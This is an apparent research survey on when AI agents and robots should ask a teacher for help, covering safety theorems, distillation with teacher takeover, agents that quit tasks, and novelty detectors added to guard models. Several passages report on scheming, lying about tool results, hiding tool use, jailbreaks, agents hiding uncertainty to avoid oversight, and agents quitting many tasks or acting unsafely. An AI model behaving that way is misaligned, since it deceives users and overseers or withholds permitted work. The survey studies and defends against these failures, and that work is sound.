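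It is also unclear how the benchmark connected Deep SVDD to the teacher. In the main text, the teacher takes over in unfamiliar states, as is usual, but in the appendix it takes over when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. Bodziony's code gives higher scores to more abnormal inputs, so the appendix's rule would call the teacher in the familiar corridor and leave the robot alone at the unfamiliar glass door.

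The same comparison appears in DuoAI's *Source code for duo_ai.policies.pyod*. *DuoAI* (Nguyen, 2025) is a later package by one of the benchmark's creators, inspired by YRC-Bench but not an official continuation of it. According to DuoAI's *PyOD (experimental)*, it uses a modified copy of PyOD, so its scores could in principle be reversed. If the benchmark's experiments followed the appendix and used ordinary PyOD scores, Deep SVDD's poor results would be almost no evidence about novelty as a trigger. Tuning could have hidden the mistake, because an extreme threshold makes the agent always or never ask for help, even when the trigger is reversed.

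Danesh and colleagues recommend confidence scores mainly for shifts that affect the agent's behavior more than the appearance of its surroundings. Harder levels of the same game are often shifts of this kind. But the robot-arm tasks changed the shapes and colors of objects, and confidence scores did clearly better there too. Either the new appearance mattered less than how unsure it made the student, or Deep SVDD detected the new appearance poorly.

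*WISER-RL* (2026) tested another trigger, disagreement between a policy's possible actions, on four suites of simulated robot tasks. When the robot seemed uncertain, a general-purpose AI model took control. Early in training, the trigger began to flag failing runs at around step 50. Later in training, it also flagged runs in which the robot was unsure but succeeded. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each suite using runs whose outcomes they knew, which YRC-0 doesn't allow.

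YRC-Bench's teachers are programs that do well on the test tasks, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a trigger still works when the help is bad. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) used teachers of varying quality, from a weak controller flying a simulated aircraft to a nearly optimal one regulating water tanks. It compared ways of using the teacher during training, with the same learning algorithm and tuning effort for each. Human teachers would also get tired and need time to understand what the robot is doing.

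The benchmark also charges the same amount for every step of help and nothing for handing over control, which favors random asking. With a 20% chance of asking at each step, the teacher acts on about 20 steps in 100, but control changes hands about 32 times. A single takeover of 20 steps needs only two switches. If each switch costs as much as five steps of help, random asking costs the equivalent of 180 steps and the single takeover costs 30. DuoAI's *Problem setting* adds a charge of this kind to the reward:

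r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · B · [teacher acts] − β · B · [control changes hands]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, B is a base penalty, and β sets the penalty for a switch.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) directly limits switching. Once a driving student asks for advice, it follows that advice for a while, then must wait before asking again. The threshold adapts during training because the researchers couldn't know in advance how large the uncertainty scores would be. The student asks if either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high, so it may ask at an intersection where its view is blocked, even if it has seen many similar ones. *When to ASK* (2026) also measures both kinds of uncertainty, but its teacher is a language model, which can use general knowledge to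 choose between several plausible routes.

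## Can asking for help in unfamiliar states be proved safe?

A proof covers every environment that meets its conditions, while experiments test only particular games, robots and teachers. Any proof about learning in dangerous places has to overcome what Plaut calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One takes it to a state where it earns a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a state where it earns 0 forever. It can't leave either state. The agent can find out which action is which only by trying one, and that may trap it in the bad state, so trial and error alone can't guarantee that it ends up in the good one.

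Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, for example by returning it to its starting point after each episode. Without such an assumption, thorough exploration is dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in any environment must try every sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. A teacher who knows which actions are safe can help the agent avoid this danger, provided that the agent asks before it acts.

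### A chance of catastrophe at every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this idea into a theorem, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2025. By a catastrophe they mean any error that nobody can repair. At each of T steps, the agent sees a state s_t and either acts or asks the teacher. Each action a has a probability μ_t(s_t, a) of avoiding catastrophe on that step, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities:

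μ_1(s_1, a_1) × μ_2(s_2, a_2) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T)

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. When the agent asks for help, the teacher shows it an action and the agent takes it. The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

The agent's regret is the teacher's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own chance. If the teacher's chance is 99% and the agent's is 95%, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as T grows. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step approach 0, which allows the total to grow. Here the total must also approach 0, because one catastrophe is enough to fail the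 whole run.

Regret compares the agent with the teacher, so low regret shows that the agent is safe only if the teacher is safe. If the teacher is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications with no reliably safe teacher.

The agent also needs some way to use old advice in new states. The theorem assumes "local generalization", meaning that advice for one state remains nearly right for similar states. If π is the teacher's policy and s and s′ are any two states,

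|μ_t(s, π(s)) − μ_t(s, π(s′))| ≤ K · ‖s − s′‖

The left side compares, in state s, the action the teacher would choose there with the action the teacher would choose in s′. The right side is the distance between the states multiplied by a constant K. Suppose the operator once advised the delivery robot when it was 50 centimeters from a staircase, and the robot is now 51 centimeters away. If K is 0.001 per centimeter, following the old advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

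### Covering a corridor with advice

A simplified case shows how this assumption limits both requests and risk. Each state is a position between 0 and 1 along a corridor. The robot asks for help whenever the nearest position with advice is more than ε away, and otherwise copies that position's advice.

The positions where the robot asks for help are all more than ε apart, so the corridor can hold at most 1/ε + 1 of them. On each step where it doesn't ask, the robot uses advice it received at a position within ε of its current one, which adds at most Kε to the risk. With ε = 1/√T, the robot makes at most √T + 1 requests, and the added risk over T steps is at most T · K/√T = K√T.

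| Steps | Threshold ε | Most requests | Share of steps | Most added risk per step | Most added risk in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 11 | 11% | 0.1K | 10K |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 1% | 0.01K | 100K |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.001K | 1,000K |

The total risk grows even though both rates go to zero, which would usually be enough in learning theory. If K is 1, the limits in the last row allow a robot that is almost certain to have a catastrophe within a million steps. A smaller ε doesn't solve this, because the limits on requests and on total risk multiply to about KT. If ε is small enough to bring the total risk below K, the limit on requests is so high that the robot could ask on every step.

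A cleverer rule can't solve it either without a further assumption. Suppose the corridor has 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each one has decided whether the robot should keep left or right. The wrong side is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in its middle, with an average added risk of K/40,000 per step. A robot that makes 1,000 requests in a million steps gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. If it visits all sections equally often and K is 1, the added risk from 450,000 wrong steps sums to about 11, so its chance of getting through is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the teacher always gets through.

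Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that any agent whose request rate goes to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. This happens even though local generalization holds throughout, because advice in one section gives no information about the next.

### Which teachers an agent can learn from

The theorem therefore also requires the teacher's policy to come from a known set of limited complexity. Either of two standard conditions from learning theory meets this requirement.

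The VC dimension of a set of policies is the size of the largest group of states that the set "shatters". A set shatters a group if, for every way of assigning one of two actions to each state, some policy in the set matches the assignment. In the corridor with 10,000 sections, any pattern of actions is possible, so the dimension is 10,000, and in the proof it grows with T. If the teacher always waits before some point and pushes after it, the dimension is 1, because no such policy pushes at one position and waits at a later one.

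The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each state after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. If the teacher follows one of 1,024 known policies, the dimension is at most 10, because the learner can predict what the majority of the remaining policies would do, and each mistake then rules out at least half of them. But for the wait-then-push teacher, the dimension is infinite. The adversary can ask about position 0.5, declare the prediction wrong, then ask about the middle of whichever half remains, and repeat this forever.

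A "smooth" adversary can't do this, because it chooses a probability distribution instead of an exact state, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the corridor can receive at most 10% of the probability. After ten halvings, the disputed stretch is 1/1,024 of the corridor, so the next state has at most about a 1% chance of landing there.

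The theorem shows that the regret and the request rate can both approach 0 if local generalization holds and either the Littlestone dimension is finite, or the VC dimension is finite and the adversary is smooth. Ordinary online learning works under the same dimension and smoothness conditions, so adding a teacher and local generalization is enough to protect against catastrophe as well.

### How the algorithm keeps the total risk small

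The corridor rule limits the cost of each unaided step but lets every one of them go wrong. The algorithm in the theorem also limits how many do. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole set, each with a weight.
2. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the teacher and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. This is a version of a standard learning method called Hedge.
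3. On other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
4. It finds the nearest state in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the teacher chose that same action. If this state is too far away, it asks again and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Whether a state counts as familiar here depends on the action being considered. A robot that has often been advised to stop near a staircase still has to ask before it drives forward there.

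For a million steps along a line, the proof's settings give a 10% chance of a random request on each step and a distance threshold of 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent departs from the teacher's choice on about 100 steps, and each departure adds at most 0.0001K to the risk. That totals at most about 0.01K, compared with 1,000K for the corridor rule. The real guarantee is weaker, because the full bound also includes the logarithm of the number of steps, T (about 14 here), the dimension of the policy set and an unspecified constant.

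About 100,000 of these requests are made at random, and at most about 10,000 are triggered by unfamiliarity, again leaving out constants. So the theorem doesn't show that a detector of unfamiliar states is enough. The random requests make mistakes rare, including mistakes in familiar states, and the detector keeps the harm from the remaining mistakes small.

### Environments without a reset

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent acts in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and gets a single run with no resets. Some actions permanently cut it off from other states.

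Regret is now the teacher's expected total reward on its own run minus the agent's expected total reward from the same start. If the teacher goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1. Some earlier work judged the agent only on the states it reached, which would rate an agent in Hell as perfect because every action there is equally bad.

The proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. Suppose the agent's departures from the teacher add up to a probability δ of reaching a state the teacher wouldn't have reached. There it may lose up to 1 on every remaining step, so its expected loss is up to about Tδ. Local generalization, applied to the probabilities of the next state, keeps δ small. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe problem's limit on total added risk.

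The total risk therefore has to shrink as T grows, because the limit on regret multiplies it by T. Under the corridor rule the total risk grows like √T, which would make that limit useless. For states on a line, their algorithm's total risk shrinks like T^(−1/4), so the regret and the number of requests both grow like T^(3/4), and the average loss per step goes to zero. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

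The rates get much worse when each state has many numbers, because the agent needs advice throughout a larger space. With n numbers per state, regret and requests both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column gives the number of steps before the guaranteed rates fall to 10%, with all constants set to 1.

| Numbers per state | Growth of regret and requests | Steps needed |
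|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 10²² |
| 128 | T^0.996 | 10²⁵⁸ |

At two steps per second, 10²² steps would take the delivery robot about 160 trillion years. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot could do much better. The agent in the proof also starts with no knowledge and learns only from the teacher's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of data would help considerably, but say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

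### Stopping when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't reach its teacher, such as a robot in a basement with no signal. The agent can either commit, which means following its existing policy, or abstain, which means doing something safe such as standing still. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each state is from a fully familiar one, where committing earns a positive reward, and the reward for committing changes by at most K per unit of distance.

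Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. If very distant states are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can't always succeed. If every state lies at distance T, committing might earn 1 each time or lose about KT at once. As in Heaven or Hell, an agent without a teacher can find out which only by trying.

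Their algorithm experiments only at moderate distances. For a million steps and states on a line, it does the following:

1. It abstains in every state more than ln T, or about 13.8, from the familiar one.
2. It divides the remaining states into bins 0.01 wide.
3. It commits in each bin until the rewards there show that committing is harmful on average, even after allowing for chance and for differences within the bin.
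4. It abstains in that bin from then on.

If K is 1, the agent loses at most about 14 from a single trial, which it can make up over a million steps. When states are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero. Part of that regret comes from false alarms, since the agent never tries the distant states, some of which would have been fine.

The rule suits a robot whose likely mistake is scuffing a parcel much better than one that could fall down a staircase. The second robot can fall after moving only a few centimeters from familiar ground, which makes K enormous. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every planned running time T. The agent can make up any finite loss if it runs for long enough, and the region where it experiments grows with T.

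In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a robot that copies an expert and may stop when the environment's dynamics have changed. With their method, the robot rarely stops in the training environment, and its regret in the new one stays low until it stops. But the method needs records of the states the same expert visited in the new environment, so the expert has to go there before the robot does.

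*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) answers a version of the question of how many misses an agent must accept to avoid false alarms. In its setting, ordinary inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary mixes in as many strange ones as it likes. The learner either predicts one of two labels, such as "push" or "wait", or abstains. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

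If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, then for any β > 0 it can ensure

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3) and expected needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β

where d is the VC dimension. With d = 1 and both β and T at a million, that means at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions. If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, fewer mistakes cost more abstentions. For d = 1, a balanced learner makes about 1,000 of each, leaving out constants, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

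Knowing exactly what is normal therefore helps a great deal, but a practical detector can only estimate it from training data. The result also counts all mistakes equally, so all 48 could be serious ones, such as falls down the stairs.

### When a small change reverses the right action

The guarantees for agents with a teacher require local generalization. Without it, every wrong action could be fatal, however close the state was to one where the teacher had given advice, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and a smooth adversary.

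Suppose a small lamp beside the elevator is green when the elevator is ready and red when it is about to move with its doors open. The operator has told the robot to drive in when the lamp was green. When it is red, the robot should wait, and driving in leaves only a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The lamp takes up 20 of the 50,000 pixels in the camera image. If distance is the share of pixels that differ, the two states are 0.0004 apart, and local generalization requires

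1 − 0.1 ≤ K × 0.0004

so K must be at least 2,250. Under the corridor rule with a threshold of 0.01, the red lamp counts as familiar and the robot drives in. The limit on the added risk, Kε, is 22.5, which is no limit at all for a probability. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a threshold of about 0.000004, less than a single pixel, and the robot would ask about almost every image. The moved coin in CoinRun is a change of this kind.

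Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a medical version, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimeters. If distance is the difference in size, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters are close together and the assumption may fail. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The same fix works for the elevator, where a K of 0.9 is enough if the lamp gets its own coordinate, with green at 0 and red at 1.

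The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or K, only the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state for which it has advice. But a distance that reflects whether old advice still applies already contains much of the information the robot would ask the operator for. For example, an engineer would think to give the lamp a coordinate only if they knew that lamps matter.

The proof also needs these distances to be exact, which Plaut and colleagues liken to having a perfect OOD detector. If the agent wrongly rates one dangerous state as close to an old one, that step can add a risk of up to 1 instead of Kε. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors compute anything like a suitable distance. Their trouble with delayed images and altered dynamics gives reason to doubt that they do. He also points out that smoothness is a poor assumption for close calls.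 For example, a robot that stops one centimeter short of the stairs is in nearly the same state as one that rolls a centimeter too far, but only the second robot falls.

Ebtekar and Cohen's approach uses no distances. Their agent keeps a probability for each of many possible environments and plans for the highest expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall to some large negative value, say −100. Long experience of good rewards makes this seem unlikely in well-understood situations, though not in novel ones. A teacher takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If the alternatives are a steady reward of 1 and a permanent −100, that happens once the chance of disaster reaches about 2%:

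0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02

Teachers also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent learns any good strategies they know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best teacher on almost all steps. They also prove that its own plan never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a teacher has done so. Entering the elevator while the lamp is red is an event with a short description, so the result might cover it even if the lamp occupies only a few pixels. However, the agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized learner that no computer can run exactly.

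### Waiting for the answer

In all the theorems with a teacher, help arrives before the agent has to act. But the delivery robot acts twice a second, so an operator who needs five seconds to look at the camera image replies ten steps late. Plaut suggests doing nothing or following a fallback policy while waiting, much as Aurora's trucks do.

The guarantee then also needs Liaw and Plaut's assumption that a safe way to wait always exists. The robot can wait in front of a red lamp, but if the lamp turns red when the robot is halfway across the elevator gap, stopping may be as dangerous as driving on. To get help in time, the robot would have to ask ten steps earlier, while the lamp was still green.

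## Does the idea carry over to language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is all the text so far, and its action is the next token. When it works as an agent, it can also use tools, for example to send an email or move money. Both the detector and the teacher are harder to provide for such a model.

A detector needs a reference set. The delivery robot's engineers have every image from its training, but Plaut notes that the text a language model first learns from is massive and usually unpublished. Engineers could instead use the post-training data, a smaller set that later shapes the model's behavior. But a conversation unlike anything in that set may still resemble thousands of pages in the original training text. Plaut therefore suggests using the model's uncertainty as a stand-in when nobody can measure unfamiliarity directly.

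In CoinRun, researchers made a teacher by training a second agent with the coin in random places. Plaut sees no obvious way to make a teacher for an agent that handles bank accounts and medical records. Small models are an exception, because a larger model can teach them.

### Letting a larger model take over during training

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. If the student only copies texts that the teacher wrote, it has the same problem as a robot trained by behavioral cloning, since it never learns to continue from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token. For the token y_t, the training signal is

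r_t = ln π_T(y_t) − ln π_S(y_t)

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, given the text so far. Suppose the student multiplies 12 by 13 and writes "146", a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5. The teacher gives it 0.001, so the signal is ln(0.001/0.5) = −6.2, and training makes the mistake less likely. This resembles DAgger, in which the teacher supplies actions for states that the student reached.

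Everything the student writes after "146" builds on the error, so some newer methods let the teacher take over and write part of the response. Too much intervention can do harm, because the student then practices on text it wouldn't have written. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of intervention while limiting the length of the responses. The student's accuracy peaked at 67.0% with no intervention, 68.5% at an intervention level of 15.6%, and only 64.5% at 31.5%, but the student with the most help kept more of its peak accuracy as training went on.

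Their method, MAESTRO, calls the teacher when the two models disagree about how to continue:

1. At each position, it finds the teacher's K most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The coverage C is the share of this probability on tokens that are also among the student's K most likely.
2. It rescales the student's probabilities for the teacher's K tokens in the same way and computes the similarity B = Σ √(p_T · p_S).
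3. The disagreement at that position is 1 − C · B.
4. At the end of each paragraph, it averages the disagreement, giving early tokens more weight because they often set the direction of the reasoning.
5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the teacher writes the next paragraph or several, depending on how large the disagreement is.

Suppose K is 3 and the teacher's top tokens are "so" (0.6), "then" (0.3) and "but" (0.1). If only "so" and "then" are also in the student's top three, C is 0.9. With rescaled student probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, B is 0.90, so the disagreement is 0.19. If only "but" is also in the student's top three, and the rescaled student probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.94.

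Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On eight mathematics benchmarks, MAESTRO averaged 31.4% for the smaller student and 47.1% for the larger one, compared with 29.7% and 45.2% for an earlier method, Relay-OPD. Relay-OPD uses a different trigger and also fixes the length of help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better timing.

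*Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decides at each token whether the teacher should step in. If the student's token isn't among the teacher's K most likely, the teacher replaces it and takes over. The teacher returns control once it writes a token among the student's K most likely. In the multiplication example, the teacher might replace "146" with "156" and continue until it writes a step the student could plausibly have written. LazyDAgger used a similar rule for returning control.

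With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this method raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 3.28 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. After 60 training steps, it was already more accurate than the ordinary method was after 279. Even between two programs, handovers were slow when the models ran separately. Running both in one purpose-built system made the process at least 21 times faster.

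Both triggers compare the student's choices with the teacher's instead of detecting OOD inputs. The teacher therefore has to process every token, as it had to supply every action in EnsembleDAgger. This is possible during training only if the teacher is a program rather than a person.

### The teacher can be lost too

A teacher that writes good solutions may be much worse at continuing a bad one. Wu and colleagues call this "teacher unanchoring". In student responses to 512 mathematics problems, they found that the teacher's next-token predictions were highly uncertain when the student's answer was wrong. Yet the measured gap between the two models shrank later in the response. A trigger based on that gap could therefore fail to activate when neither model can continue the response well.

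*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift in 2,048 student responses. It used a branching factor, e^H, where H is the entropy of the teacher's next-token probabilities. If the teacher is choosing evenly among eight tokens, for example, the factor is 8. The factor rose as the responses went on, and the share of responses that had stayed within the teacher's top choices fell rapidly.

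A simple remedy is to ask the teacher only about the beginning of each response. ADWIN does this and adjusts the length during training, checking that the shorter text would change the student in roughly the same direction as the full text. This reduced computation by a factor of up to 4.1, with comparable or better accuracy. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used only the first 10% of the maximum response length. For one pair of models, average accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.3%, while training time fell from 29.7 hours to 5.3. For another, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.1%.

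These savings are only indirect evidence about the teacher, since the opening of a solution may contain most of what the student needs to learn. Uncertainty also isn't the same as error. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of distance more directly in a navigation task, where a teacher trained to reach one target gave reliable feedback near its usual path and increasingly noisy feedback farther away. But a student that has drifted can sometimes still be helped. Wang and colleagues found that takeovers worked best partway through a response, not at the start.

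In the cost rule, the student's chance of failure, p, and the teacher's, q, can thus rise together, as in the flooded basement. But here the teacher knows the subject well, and q rises because the student's mistakes have led to a text the teacher would hardly ever have produced. A trigger that fires only on the most unfamiliar text may therefore bring in the teacher when its advice is worst.

### Agents that can quit

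A deployed agent with no better model to call can stop and explain the problem to the user. The user may know less than the agent about most things but still know what they meant. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. An evaluator model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

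In one example, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent assumes the first address is right and sends the money. With a "simple quit" prompt, which allows it to stop at any time, the agent notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With a "specified quit" prompt, which requires it to stop if it can't rule out harm from any available action or needs more information to act safely, the agent asks the user which address to use.

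The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17. The averages combine very different responses to the specified prompt:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
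| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88, 1.30 | 1.05, 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained only 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, so the average loss in helpfulness across both groups was closer to zero.

The scoring may partly explain how Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score largely measures whether the agent completed the task safely. An agent that sends the Bitcoin to a guessed address can therefore lose points on both scales. Plaut removed the references to safety from the scoring instructions and then trained four open models for safety,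 helpfulness or both. Across these versions, safer models were consistently less helpful (R² = 0.77). This experiment changed the models' training, not their prompts, but it suggests that the 0.03 drop understates how much helpfulness an agent loses by quitting.

The study also had no control prompt that told the agent to be careful without mentioning quitting. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that it can't show whether quitting itself made the agents safer, and plans to add such a control. General caution probably contributed to GPT-5's improvement by making it act more carefully on some of the tasks it finished. GPT-5 quit 17 tasks, and its average safety score rose by 0.33. For quitting alone to produce that rise, those 17 tasks would have had to gain an average of 2.8 points on a scale that only goes up to 3.

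A useful quitting rule should also let the agent carry out harmless tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 got less than half. Some agents recognized the problem too late. One canceled a flight before finding that it couldn't book the replacement.

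Agents also act unsafely more often when they have no safe way to do what the user asked. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that leading models took unsafe actions 27% to 40% of the time in such cases, compared with 5% to 7% when a safe way existed. Stopping to ask would help most when no safe way exists.

### Token probabilities as a warning

An engineer could also use the agent's token probabilities to decide when it should stop, instead of leaving that decision to the agent. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were overconfident and often gave answers a probability above 0.95, though only about 60% of those answers were right. But wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. The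 AUROC for telling them apart ranged from 0.525 for the weakest model to 0.842 for GPT-4o, and more accurate models generally had higher AUROCs.

A threshold can work with poorly calibrated probabilities as long as they rank answers usefully. Plaut and colleagues chose a threshold for each model using just 20 questions with known answers, and let the model decline to answer below it. When a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 per 100 questions, but GPT-4o's only from 59.9 to 61.4.

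An agent may write thousands of tokens rather than the single token of a multiple-choice answer, and it can phrase an email in many good ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* handles varied phrasing by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. By this measure, models trained only to predict text are well calibrated on open-ended questions, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks the calibration. These results don't show whether a low probability would warn an agent before it sends the Bitcoin.

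### OOD detectors beside safety classifiers

Developers often run a guard model beside a language model. A guard model is a classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize unsafe conversations, and it may miss kinds of failure that those examples didn't include. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an OOD detector could catch these failures. To avoid relying on guard models with unpublished training data, the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and used those seven kinds as test sets. The base models' original training text probably still described some of these failures.

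They added two novelty scores to the guard model's score. Perplexity is higher when a model trained on safe conversations assigns lower probability, on average, to the conversation's tokens. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's hidden features for the conversation are from its features for safe conversations. The sum can therefore raise an alarm if a conversation looks either unsafe or very unfamiliar. They set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged with a 9-billion-parameter model.

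| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
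| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of the eight rows above | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless chats in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding the detectors to a small guard model worked at least as well as using a guard model 20 times larger. But the Mahalanobis version flagged nearly every harmless Swahili chat and almost none of the insecure code. The Swahili chats are unfamiliar but harmless, like the Christmas tree in the lobby. A false claim that a tool worked is more like the moved coin, because it differs from an ordinary conversation by only a few tokens. Feng and colleagues found that averaging perplexity over a whole conversation dilutes such a small signal.

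Adding 20 harmless Swahili chats to the detector's reference set cut the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. Developers can therefore fix a false alarm with a few examples once they know about it. They would still have to review the first alarms from each new language or subject, and the fix doesn't help with the failures the detector misses.

### An agent that doesn't want to ask

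An agent with bad aims might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts that this is likely, but replies that asking for help belongs in the process of training an agent to have the right aims, not in catching one that already has the wrong ones. That training can continue after deployment. If the designer makes the agent uncertain about its true objective, the agent has a reason to ask, because it can learn more from the answer about what it should be doing.

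This is a fair answer to a charge of naivety, but it leaves a lot for training to achieve. Training has to keep the agent uncertain about its objective until someone has answered the question that matters. The CoinRun student had no bad intentions, but nothing in its training had made it uncertain that going right was the goal. Plaut points to his theorems as a concrete example, but they cover an algorithm that asks for help because its designers programmed it to. They don't show that training would produce an agent that chooses to ask.

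Plaut's experiments with ToolEmu give some evidence that trained caution can last. Models trained for safety kept 84% of their safety gain after further training for helpfulness. However, he tested four fairly small models that had no apparent reason to hide anything. The models also didn't learn a strategy that was both safe and helpful, although the training data contained one, which was to gather information and then offer the user clear options.

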